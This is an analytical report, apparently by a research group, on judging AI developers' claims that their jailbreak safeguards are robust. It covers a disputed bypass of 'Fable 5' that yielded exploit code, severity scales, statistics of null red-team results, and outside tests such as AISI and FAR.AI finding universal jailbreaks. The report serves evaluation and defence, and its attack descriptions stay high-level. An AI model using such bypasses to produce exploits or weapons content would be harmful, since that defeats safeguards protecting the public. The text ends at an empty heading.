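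Whether an attacker could do so is a factual question, and the accounts conflict. If the workaround opened Mythos's full cyber abilities, it was close to universal and Anthropic's description was badly wrong. Nobody published evidence that it did. The directive doesn't settle the matter, because the government may have had other reasons for it. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. On June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), still described the severity of the jailbreak as contested.

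The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic published a fuller account the same day, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks. Anthropic confirmed that the attack had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Moussouris's account mentions scripts for testing repairs but not this demonstration, although a single script could serve both purposes. Anthropic said that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration.

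This is good evidence that the output in the report wasn't dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the attack was harmless, because the researchers had aimed it at known and planted flaws, which are easy targets. The same attack might still have helped with flaws that only Mythos can find. Someone would have to try it on hard targets to find out, and Anthropic doesn't report having done so.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It didn't say how many cases it tried or how much they varied. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to block this behavior would make the model worse for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were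 "extraordinarily strong", by Anthropic's account.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with the new classifier in place. Outsiders could attack it again, but nobody with ordinary access could check whether the original bypass had been as narrow as Anthropic said.

### Two scales for severity

During the dispute, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. CNAS published a proposed method on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, and Anthropic published a draft for cyber jailbreaks after the model returned. Both use four axes, three of which roughly match.

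| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain: how far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the output is, and whether it is already available |
| How widely the jailbreak works | Breadth: the number of distinct hacking tasks or targets | Universality: one prompt, many in a domain, or many across several domains |
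| Who can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion, which includes how many people can reproduce it |
| The effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How long an interaction it survives | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a conversation, or a long task the model performs by itself |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that gets one answer may fail during a hacking operation with hundreds of steps. Anthropic's axis for ease of weaponization measures how much skill someone needs to use a jailbreak once they have it, which CNAS covers only in part.

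Only Anthropic converts its axes into a rating, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise at their discretion but never lower. That rule sensibly restrains a company grading its own failures, but the four scores are also judgments. If graders score capability gain as zero, they stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

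On Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would presumably get this lowest rating, because other models could do the same things. An official who believed that it opened Mythos's full abilities would score it high on capability gain and reach a very different rating. Using the scale wouldn't have resolved the dispute, but both sides would have seen which fact they disagreed about.

CNAS puts more weight on who does the grading. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack, try it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. Anthropic is developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and plans to use it to decide how fast to respond to the reports it receives. If the government had followed CNAS's process in June, officials would have had their own comparison with other models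 before acting, and wouldn't have needed to rely on Amazon's account or Anthropic's.

Anthropic's scale also has a moving baseline, because it measures capability gain against the tools that exist when someone grades the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been severe, since no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

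This works well for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes severity a poor measure of how strong a safeguard is. The safeguard failed in the same way in both cases. A developer's severity record could improve simply because competitors' models got better at hacking. In 2025, Anthropic instead defined harm for weapons relative to the tools attackers had in 2023. With a fixed baseline, a jailbreak doesn't become less severe when another company releases a dangerous model.

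### From "universal" to "critical"

Because of the new scale, Anthropic's headline claim changed between June and September from no universal jailbreak to no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also applies the new wording to Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

The new claim, of finding no critical jailbreak, is weaker than a claim of finding no universal one. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack, and it works on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. If a jailbreak has to be universal to be critical, then finding no universal jailbreak implies finding no critical one. But a developer that reports no critical jailbreak could still have found a universal one, because a universal jailbreak that takes an expert a month to find and great skill to use might be rated below critical.

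Confidential testing widens this gap. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Testers who work under a confidentiality agreement with a developer are trusted reporters of this kind. If one of them found a universal jailbreak and told only Anthropic, the jailbreak would score lower because it was secret, although Anthropic could still raise the rating at its discretion. A secret jailbreak is less of an immediate threat than a public one, but the safeguard is equally weak in both cases.

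On June 30, Anthropic could still say that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Readers can't tell from the September sentence about the same model whether that was still true after another two months of attacks, which makes comparisons over time difficult. This doesn't mean that Anthropic was hiding a universal jailbreak. According to the same card, Trajectory Labs found none for Fable 5.1, so the older criterion still appears in the accounts of individual tests.

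Anthropic handled a similar change much better in its in-house test. For the September card, it removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded one of the graders and set the number of runs at eight per model. Any of these changes could have shifted the success rate, so Anthropic ran the new version on Fable 5, Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as well as on Fable 5.1. Readers can compare those four models, though not with the percentages published in June. Anthropic could have made the headline claim comparable across models too by reporting, for each one, whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak and whether anyone had found a critical one.

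## What follows from a report that no jailbreak was found?

A test can end without a jailbreak because the safeguard was strong or because the attackers were weak. Statistics can help a reader tell which, but developers often leave out the information about the attackers that this requires.

### The rule of three

Doctors faced a similar problem before AI developers did. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons that a series of operations without a complication doesn't show that the risk is zero. It recommended a shortcut called the rule of three: if an event hasn't occurred in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

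To see where the 3 comes from, suppose that every attempt on a safeguard independently has the same probability *p* of success. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks as *p* grows. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%, so the upper bound is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation works well once *n* is above 30.

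In the January 2026 study by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system, and no attack got answers to all eight questions. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate *p* of 3/198,000, or about 0.0015%, which is one success in 66,000 attempts. Attackers can try many times, and at that rate the chance of at least one success in 100,000 further attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100,000, or about 78%.

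The 78% depends only on the ratio of further attempts to tested ones. If future attackers made as many attempts as the testers, the bound would allow a 95% chance of at least one success, whether each group made a thousand attempts or a billion. So the rule can never exclude a jailbreak by attackers who make as many attempts as the testers did, and a popular product may attract far more.

The bound is also too loose to show that the production system is better than the 2025 design. Bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to that older design, or about 0.0006% of queries. The upper bound for the production system is 2.6 times as high.

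Still, the 78% is a worst case rather than a forecast, because it treats the highest plausible rate as the true one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against using the upper bound this way in further calculations. One of their examples is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, which caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, 12 times the known rate for the older agent. Few doctors would have expected the new agent to be that dangerous, so Winkler and colleagues started from a prior, a statement of what someone believes before seeing the data, and centered it on the older agent's rate. The upper bound fell to 0.11%.

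The forecast for jailbreaks also depends heavily on the prior. A prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives about a 34% chance of a success in the next 100,000 attempts. Another standard prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, gives about 18%. Statisticians use both when they want the prior to have little influence, but when there have been zero successes, the choice between them strongly affects the result. Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what is already known instead. In their medical example, this made the outlook better than the rule of three suggested. For jailbreaks, it might make the outlook worse than those two priors suggest, since attackers found universal jailbreaks for all three of the earlier designs in the same study.

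### Why the bound fails for jailbreaks

The rule needs separate trials with the same chance of success. Patients come fairly close to this, because one patient's reaction to a drug rarely affects the next patient's. Jailbreak attempts don't, since a query is often a small variation on the one before. It isn't even clear what a single trial is:

| What counts as one trial | Trials in the test | 95% upper bound per trial |
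|---|---|---|
| One query | 198,000 | 0.0015% |
| A set of eight queries, one for each question | At most 24,750 | At least 0.012% |
| 30 hours of work, the time the most successful attack took | About 58 | About 5% |

All three rows describe the same test. The last row is arguably the closest to how people find universal jailbreaks, and it does not rule out that one such effort in 20 would succeed.

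The count of 198,000 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues counted every query from participants who triggered refusals on more than 5% of their queries, to leave out people who were using the bounty program for other purposes. The filter is reasonable, but participants who passed it may also have sent harmless queries, which count as attempts. It also excludes anyone careful enough to trigger very few refusals, who may be the kind of attacker that developers most need to worry about.

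Attackers also learn during and after a test. They can see from each block what to avoid, so the thousandth attempt may have a better chance than the first. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse and share it, and the success rate jumps from nearly zero to whatever that jailbreak achieves. The methods available to all attackers also improve. CNAS notes that AISI developed a stronger automated method in February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its null result. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This doesn't refute Anthropic's result, since GPT-5.5 is a different company's model, but it shows how quickly a list of failed attacks can become outdated.

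A further assumption is that the attacks in the test resemble later ones. Testers can't draw a random sample of jailbreaks, as pollsters do with voters, because nobody has a list of all possible jailbreaks. Instead, they try the ones that occur to them.

The attacks that red-teamers think of depend partly on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested this with an AI model as the attacker. They rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions, which differed in the type of harm and in how precisely they named it. They then ran 22,500 attacks on five target models, using the same attacking model, software and grader throughout.

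Broad instructions and very specific ones both led to higher success rates than those in between. Instructions with examples of harm tended to produce more successes, and instructions that defined the harm explicitly produced fewer. The experiment shows that two tests with the same attacker and the same number of attempts can find different numbers of weaknesses if their instructions differ. Feffer and colleagues conclude that results are "uninterpretable" without the instructions behind them. This is slightly overstated, because a reader can learn something from a null result without seeing the instructions, and human attackers may be less sensitive to wording than an AI model.

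*Assurances in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) recounts John Rushby's 1992 argument against this kind of extrapolation in software. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict how the rest will behave, because a bridge responds smoothly to small changes in load. Software lacks this smoothness, so a program that handles one input correctly may fail on an almost identical one. Böhme replies that modern statistical methods work without smoothness. However, they require the tested inputs to come from the same source as later ones, and an attacker with a new idea changes that source.

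Some errors make the safeguard look worse than it is. Bounty hunters got practice questions and grading rubrics that a criminal wouldn't have, and a company can ban an account that keeps triggering blocks, so a real attacker might get far fewer tries than the testers did. The true risk could therefore be above or below the figure from the rule of three, and readers can't tell which from the number of attempts alone.

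### How far a null result should change a reader's mind

A more useful calculation starts from detection power, the probability that a test would have found a jailbreak if one existed. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody could break a safeguard within a set attack budget, such as 100 hours of expert work, and the developer then reports that its testers found nothing. How far the reader should lower that 80% depends on the test's detection power.

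If 80 of 100 safeguards can be broken, a test with 30% power would find jailbreaks for 24 of the 80 and miss the other 56. The 20 strong safeguards would also pass, making 76 null results. Of those 76 safeguards, 56, or 74%, can still be broken. With 90% power, the test would miss only 8, and the share would fall to 8 out of 28, or 29%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *P* is the prior probability that the safeguard can be broken and *D* is the detection power, then after a null result:

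probability that it can be broken = *P*(1 − *D*) / [*P*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *P*)]

| Belief before the test | After a null result, 90% power | 30% power | 5% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 41% | 49% |
| 80% | 29% | 74% | 79% |
| 95% | 66% | 93% | 95% |

If a test has 5% power, meaning a 5% chance of finding a jailbreak when one exists, a null result should barely change a reader's view. With 90% power, it should persuade a reader who thought the safeguard could probably be broken that it probably can't. To lower an 80% prior that the safeguard can be broken to below 50%, a test needs more than 75% power, and to lower it to below 5%, it needs almost 99%.

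If a developer publishes the null result but not the details of the test, readers can't tell which of 29%, 74% and 79% applies. A reader who thinks the three levels of power are equally likely should end up at 70%, but that figure mostly reflects a guess about the test. Anthropic's staff know who attacked and what they tried, so they might reasonably end up near 29% while an outsider with the same prior stays near 79%.

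The test's power depends on how much time the reader assumes an attacker has and on how well the grader recognizes jailbreaks. If the reader is worried about a team with six months and the testers had a week, the power is the chance that a week's testing would reveal what the team could find in six months. If the testers have a 60% chance of producing a jailbreak and the grader recognizes only half of them, the power is 30%. Selective reporting weakens the evidence further, because a developer that publishes only the tests that found no jailbreak will have some to publish even if its safeguards are weak.

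The formula treats safeguards as either breakable or not, but many claims are about how hard a safeguard is to break. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, handles such claims by comparing a weak safeguard with a strong one. Suppose an attack campaign breaks the weak one with probability *q*₁ and the strong one with probability *q*₀. If *n* independent campaigns all fail, the odds that the safeguard is the weak one change by a factor of [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*. For example, if a skilled team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones, one failed campaign would cut those odds to a ninth of their earlier value.

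A failed prompt from a fixed list provides much less evidence than a failure by the skilled team. If a prompt works 0.1% of the time on a weak safeguard and 0.05% of the time on a strong one, it takes about 4,400 failed prompts to match one failure by the team. A list of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set, would cut the odds that the safeguard is weak by less than a quarter, so a large number of failed attempts can still be weak evidence.

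A high attack success rate doesn't make a test informative either. If a team breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 90% of strong ones, a single failure gives no clue about which kind it faced. An informative test needs attackers who usually beat weak safeguards and usually lose to strong ones. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, chose these success rates as illustrations and didn't measure them. The paper also doesn't settle how the results would change for attackers who adapt as they go.

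### Estimating detection power

The most direct way to estimate power is to have the same attackers try to break a system known to be weaker. If they can't, their failure on the stronger one is little evidence that it is robust. Anthropic included this kind of control in its in-house test of Claude Fable 5 by running the same attacking program against older models.

The bounty on the 2025 design can serve as a rough control for the 2026 result. It produced four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.14 on average, and the chance of finding none would be e^(−1.14), or 32%. The 2026 test therefore had about a 68% chance of finding at least one in a system as weak as the 2025 design. By Bayes' rule, finding none would lower an 80% prior probability that the system was that weak to 56%.

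Four jailbreaks are too few to estimate the rate precisely. For a count of four, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying average runs from about 1.1 to 10.2, so the power could be anywhere between 27% and 95%. The changes to the bounty between the two tests may also have raised or lowered its power.

The same study shows that a control can overstate a test's power. Bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to the third design and found no universal jailbreak. By the calculation above, that test had 96% power, enough to lower the probability that one existed from 80% to 13%. Yet experts outside the program broke the same design. The older design, used as the control, probably had weaknesses that were easier to find. Attackers who find easy weaknesses in a control may be much less likely to find difficult ones.

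Another option is to plant a weakness and check whether the attacks find it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues did this with image classifiers, AI systems that identify what is in a picture. Researchers had published many defenses meant to stop tiny changes to a picture from fooling a classifier, and had tested them with their own attacks. Zimmermann and colleagues modified 13 of these defenses so that a successful attack was certain to exist, then reran the original attacks. An attack passed if it found the planted weakness at least 95% of the time.

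Eleven of the 13 original evaluations failed. In one, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time, and the researchers traced part of the problem to a mistake in the evaluation code. After they fixed the mistake and ran the attack for longer, the share of pictures on which the real defense held up fell from about 60% to 1% or less, which showed that the original claim had rested on an attack too weak to reveal the problem.

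Passing such a check doesn't prove that an attack is good enough, since two flawed evaluations passed. One had an error that the check couldn't detect, and in the other the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing found it more than 75% of the time. The results show that competent researchers can badly overestimate their own defenses and still pass peer review. They don't show that 85% of published evaluations are bad, because the 13 defenses weren't a random sample, and other researchers had already broken 11 of them.

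A developer could adapt this idea to a closed safeguard by opening a gap in a copy of its classifier, giving some bounty hunters the copy without telling them it was altered, and counting how many find the gap. The gap would have to be about as hard to find as the weaknesses that worry the developer. Outsiders can't run this check because they can't alter the classifier.

A test's power can also be estimated from the time attackers need to succeed, as long as the record includes those who never did. In the 2025 design, the average time behind each universal jailbreak was 27 hours. Dividing the later test's 1,736 hours by 27 gives about 64 universal jailbreaks expected from a system as weak as the 2025 design, whereas the estimate from query counts is about one. The first estimate is too high because the 27-hour average leaves out the time unsuccessful attackers spent.

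Suppose ten attackers each get up to 40 hours to break a weak system. Four succeed, after 25 hours on average, and the other six use all their time. That makes four successes in 340 hours, or one per 85 hours. If the chance of success per hour stays constant, a 400-hour test has a 99% chance of breaking an equally weak system and a 38% chance of breaking one that is ten times as hard to break.

The chance of success per hour probably changes during a test, so testers could plot how many of the eight questions their best attack answers after one, ten and 100 hours. If the number reaches two on the first day and never rises, more time might not help much. If it is still rising when the test ends, the null result may only mean that the test was too short. For the 2026 test, a reader would want to know how long the attacker who found the one high-risk vulnerability kept trying afterward.

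Software testers have a related method for deciding when to stop. They often use fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. Böhme describes meeting a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme set neither a minimum amount of fuzzing nor an acceptable level of remaining risk, so individual researchers decided when to stop based mostly on their experience.

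He proposes estimating the chance that the next input will reveal a behavior not yet seen. A simple estimate is the number of behaviors seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. An undiscovered flaw would be a new behavior, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes such a flaw. His related work, *STADS* (2018), reports that this chance was roughly two in 100 million about 100 hours into one test.

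A developer could apply the method to jailbreaks by sorting attempts into techniques. If 2,000 of 198,000 attempts used a technique that nobody else tried, the chance that the next attempt brings a new technique would be about 1%, and many techniques would remain untried. But this estimate applies only if the same attackers continue. An expert who joins later with new tools might try a new technique on the first day.

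### Hours and skill

Developers like to report hours because they are easy to understand and add up. But 1,736 hours could mean 868 people who each spent two hours, or ten people who each spent a working month. If finding a jailbreak takes 30 hours of getting to know the system, the ten have a reasonable chance of finding it, while the 868 have almost none unless they share what they learn with each other.

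Skill matters even more, because an expert may start with methods that a beginner wouldn't discover in a year. No number of beginner hours necessarily equals an expert hour. Automation makes hours harder still to compare. If someone spends an hour setting up an attacking program and lets it run all weekend, that could be recorded as one hour or as 60. In the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Two of these exercises could take the same total hours but differ greatly in how likely they were to find a jailbreak if one existed.

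### What a null result does support

A null result is good evidence about the attackers who took part and others like them. Suppose ten experts, working separately, each broke the old version of a safeguard in about a week, then each spent four weeks on the new version and failed. That is 40 weeks of work without a success, so by the rule of three, the upper bound on their success rate is 3/40 per week, or about one success every 13 weeks. If an expert's chance of success is about the same each week, the new version is at least 13 times as hard for these experts as the old one. The rule is more reliable here than for 198,000 queries because the experts work separately and have already broken something similar.

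This kind of conclusion also applies to weaker attackers. If the ten experts fail in a month, an amateur working alone for a weekend will very likely fail too, though the amateur's chances improve greatly if an expert publishes a jailbreak to copy. The conclusion doesn't apply to stronger attackers, such as a government team with better tools.

If the same attackers break one company's model but not another's, with equal effort and the same success criterion, the second model is probably harder for similar attackers to break. This doesn't show that either model is safe enough, but it could still help a customer choose between them.

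### Can a robustness claim be proved wrong?

Herley argues that security claims are unfalsifiable in a narrow sense. Security is about the future, and nobody can observe that an attack will never happen. For example, he has used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't show that the password is secure.

No observation can establish that a system is secure. Nobody can therefore refute the claim that a particular protection is *necessary*, because that would require finding a system that is secure without it. One successful attack, however, refutes the claim that a protection is *sufficient*. When a developer says its safeguards withstand a certain kind of attacker, it is claiming that they are sufficient, so by Herley's reasoning the claim can be proved wrong.

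Outsiders can test a robustness claim only if the developer states its conditions. Herley objects to phrases like "a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody can settle whether a given attacker qualifies. Nor can anyone settle whether a system offers "strong protection." A claim that no team of five experienced attackers will get all eight answers within 200 hours could be shown to be false, so it means more if attempts to refute it fail.

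His argument also applies to some of the developers' critics. Someone who says that a safeguard will be broken eventually, without giving a date, can't be proved wrong however long it holds. The same goes for a developer that says a classifier is necessary to prevent a disaster. Herley warns that such claims make protections pile up, because new attacks justify adding more and no observation justifies removing any. This makes things worse for users, for instance when a stricter classifier blocks harmless requests.

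Herley's central point is that no observation can show for certain that a system is secure. A null result can still make security more probable, as the fall from 80% to 29% illustrates. Herley accepts this, and calls probabilistic approaches "very useful in practice" when they assume attackers with realistic limits. It would be a mistake to demand more than probabilistic evidence from AI developers in the name of science, especially as Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little agreement about what "scientific" means in security research.

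In-house tests are better understood through the old security saying that anyone can design a lock he can't pick himself. The designer has already fixed every weakness he could think of, so his failure to pick the lock mostly shows the limits of his imagination. His test has low statistical power to detect the weaknesses that remain. The image-classifier results fit this well, because the researchers who designed the defenses also chose the attacks.

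But the saying can be unfair to a developer with a capable red team. The team can see the classifier's scores and weights, which outsiders can't, and this should help it find weaknesses that a bounty hunter would miss. When Anthropic reports that its own people couldn't break a safeguard, it is most useful to know whether they have broken comparable safeguards built by others.

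## Have developers' claims held up when outsiders tested?

Outsiders have repeatedly broken safeguards that developers described as strong. But they have seldom proved a published claim false, because most claims are only about the results of one test or a new safeguard's improvement over an old one.

The table compares several claims with outside tests of the same system or a closely related one. AISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models around their release, and the developers published its findings in their system cards. For GPT-5.6, our account of the findings comes from a blog summary of the card by the security vendor Penligent. FAR.AI published its own results in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

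| Developer's claim | Outside test | Access | Effort | Success criterion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: no universal jailbreak of a prototype in 3,000 hours, and an updated version is similarly robust | Public demonstration | Chat with the guarded model, plus an automated grader | About 3,700 hours | One jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all eight questions | One success, by Anthropic's ruling |
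| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 at launch blocks all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its outside campaigns | AISI | A pre-launch version and OpenAI's list of harmful requests | Six hours of expert work | Prohibited content for every request on the list | One success; AISI couldn't verify the final fix |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 has its most robust safeguards yet | AISI, according to Penligent | Pre-launch versions | Hours, for some attacks | A universal jailbreak that also supports long hacking tasks | At least one success in every round |
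| Anthropic: Fable 5's cyber safeguards are extremely difficult to break, and a bounty found no universal jailbreak | AISI | The launch version of the safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then completion of long hacking tasks | Answers within hours, but only some steps of the long tasks |
| The same claims about GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 | FAR.AI | Public API | 1,500 fixed attacks per model | Success on at least 75% of the requests in one field | No success |

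### The 2025 public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its new classifiers. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic had left the classifiers unchanged all week so that attackers could keep working on the same target, and had announced prizes on the third day. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

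The demonstration was consistent with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the prototype, because it tested a different version. But it refuted the stronger conclusion a reader might have drawn, that classifiers of this kind had no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned against that conclusion in its original announcement, which said the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak.

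Whether the demonstration contradicted the claim of "similar" robustness depends on which successes count. Anthropic accepted one jailbreak as universal. At an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000/3,700), or about 44%, so the two systems could be equally strong. If all four participants who answered every question count, that chance falls to about 4%, and the prototype looks stronger than the system in the demonstration. Both figures assume that an hour of attacking was equivalent in the two tests, which is doubtful. The prototype's attackers also had two more questions to answer.

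The attackers were outsiders, but the test was not independent, because Anthropic wrote the questions, built the grader and made the final rulings. The grader made some mistakes. Anthropic estimated that a better setup would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two participants who had stopped at the last question.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave AISI a list of malicious cyber requests to use against GPT-5.5. AISI found a jailbreak that got the model to produce prohibited content for every request on the list, including in long tasks where it used software tools. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

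In the same card, OpenAI writes that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. AISI's result doesn't contradict this, because OpenAI's claim covers attacks that testers in those campaigns had already reported. The claim may be true, but a model that blocks every known attack can still be vulnerable to new ones. How the final version handled new attacks is the more important question, and it remained open when GPT-5.5 launched because the configuration problem prevented AISI from finding out.

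OpenAI's internal safety advisory group also concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks." AISI's six-hour success makes that harder to believe but can't disprove it, because OpenAI doesn't say how quickly an expert would have to succeed for the safeguards to count as insufficient.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls the new safeguards the company's most robust yet and reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks. It also says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the family's three models, block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier ones. The tenfold figure mostly measures how strict the safeguards are, because a filter that blocks far more borderline requests will score well even if a skilled attacker can still get through. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards inconvenience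 harmless users.

OpenAI also ran a jailbreak test on the models without their production classifiers. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, so any large improvement in robustness has to come from the other layers. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive."

According to Penligent, the card also reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones. If this account is right, it is worse for OpenAI than a single break, because fixing individual attacks left others to be found. It also suggests that the enormous automated search missed weaknesses that experts could find quickly.

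The claim "most robust yet" could still be true even if experts broke GPT-5.6 within a day, because the same experts might have needed only half as long to break GPT-5.5. To check, a reader would need to know how long AISI took to break each model under the same conditions.

### Claude Fable 5

AISI did less well against Fable 5. It got the model to answer single questions within hours, then spent about two more days extending the attack to long tasks. It sometimes got the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole task. When Anthropic released the model, AISI was still testing and modifying the attack to try to complete the tasks.

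Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak in this card as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously." AISI hadn't found one by that definition, so Anthropic's June 30 statement that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 is consistent with AISI's interim account. But AISI's early attack got answers in areas such as vulnerability discovery and exploitation, and it might have qualified as universal under a definition based on how many questions were answered. Readers can't check this because AISI doesn't give the share of questions that the attack unlocked.

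Anthropic also wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand top experts for several days. AISI got a harmful answer within hours, which contradicts this if one such answer counts as a failure. If failure means that an attacker can reliably complete long tasks, the classifiers held throughout AISI's testing, which had lasted only about two days.

The best evidence from a longer attack comes from Trajectory Labs, which mostly tested Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. It got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, one of the realistic tasks on Anthropic's list. The testers had developed the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. They spent roughly another five days on an automated method published by AISI researchers and found no universal jailbreak. Another firm, ALICE, found that the classifiers blocked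 borderline requests inconsistently, but it couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks.

Taken together, these results support Anthropic's summary that the safeguards are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI compared the four companies' models through their public APIs in June and July 2026.

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500. All 1,500 were fixed in advance.

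The researchers then needed to know whether each attack worked on many requests or just a few. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they used three stages:

1. Each attack faced eight requests per field and advanced in any field where it succeeded on at least four.
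2. It then faced 24 new requests in that field and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and field.

An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three automated graders, which checked whether it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful details on a rubric.

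| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-composed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The researchers also tested three older models and found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

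The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be chance, and the models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind their cost estimates. The results are strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had weak safeguards in several fields. Timm and colleagues don't compare the results with any claim by Google or xAI, so they don't show that either company said anything false.

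The dollar figures are less reliable than the ranking. The $58 for Grok is the total spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It depends on the price of the company's API as well as its safeguards, so a cheaper model looks easier to break. The researchers also calculated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a first universal jailbreak, after discounting near-duplicates. For Grok, this was between $102 and $206 in the four fields where they found one. Cyber was the most expensive of the four by this measure, but FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, lists it as Grok's cheapest field, at $24.

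Outside testers, like developers, can leave out conditions when they summarize their results. The launch post also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested." The full report supports a narrower claim, because a jailbreak counted if it was universal in at least one field, and none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology.

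### A price for safeguards that nobody broke

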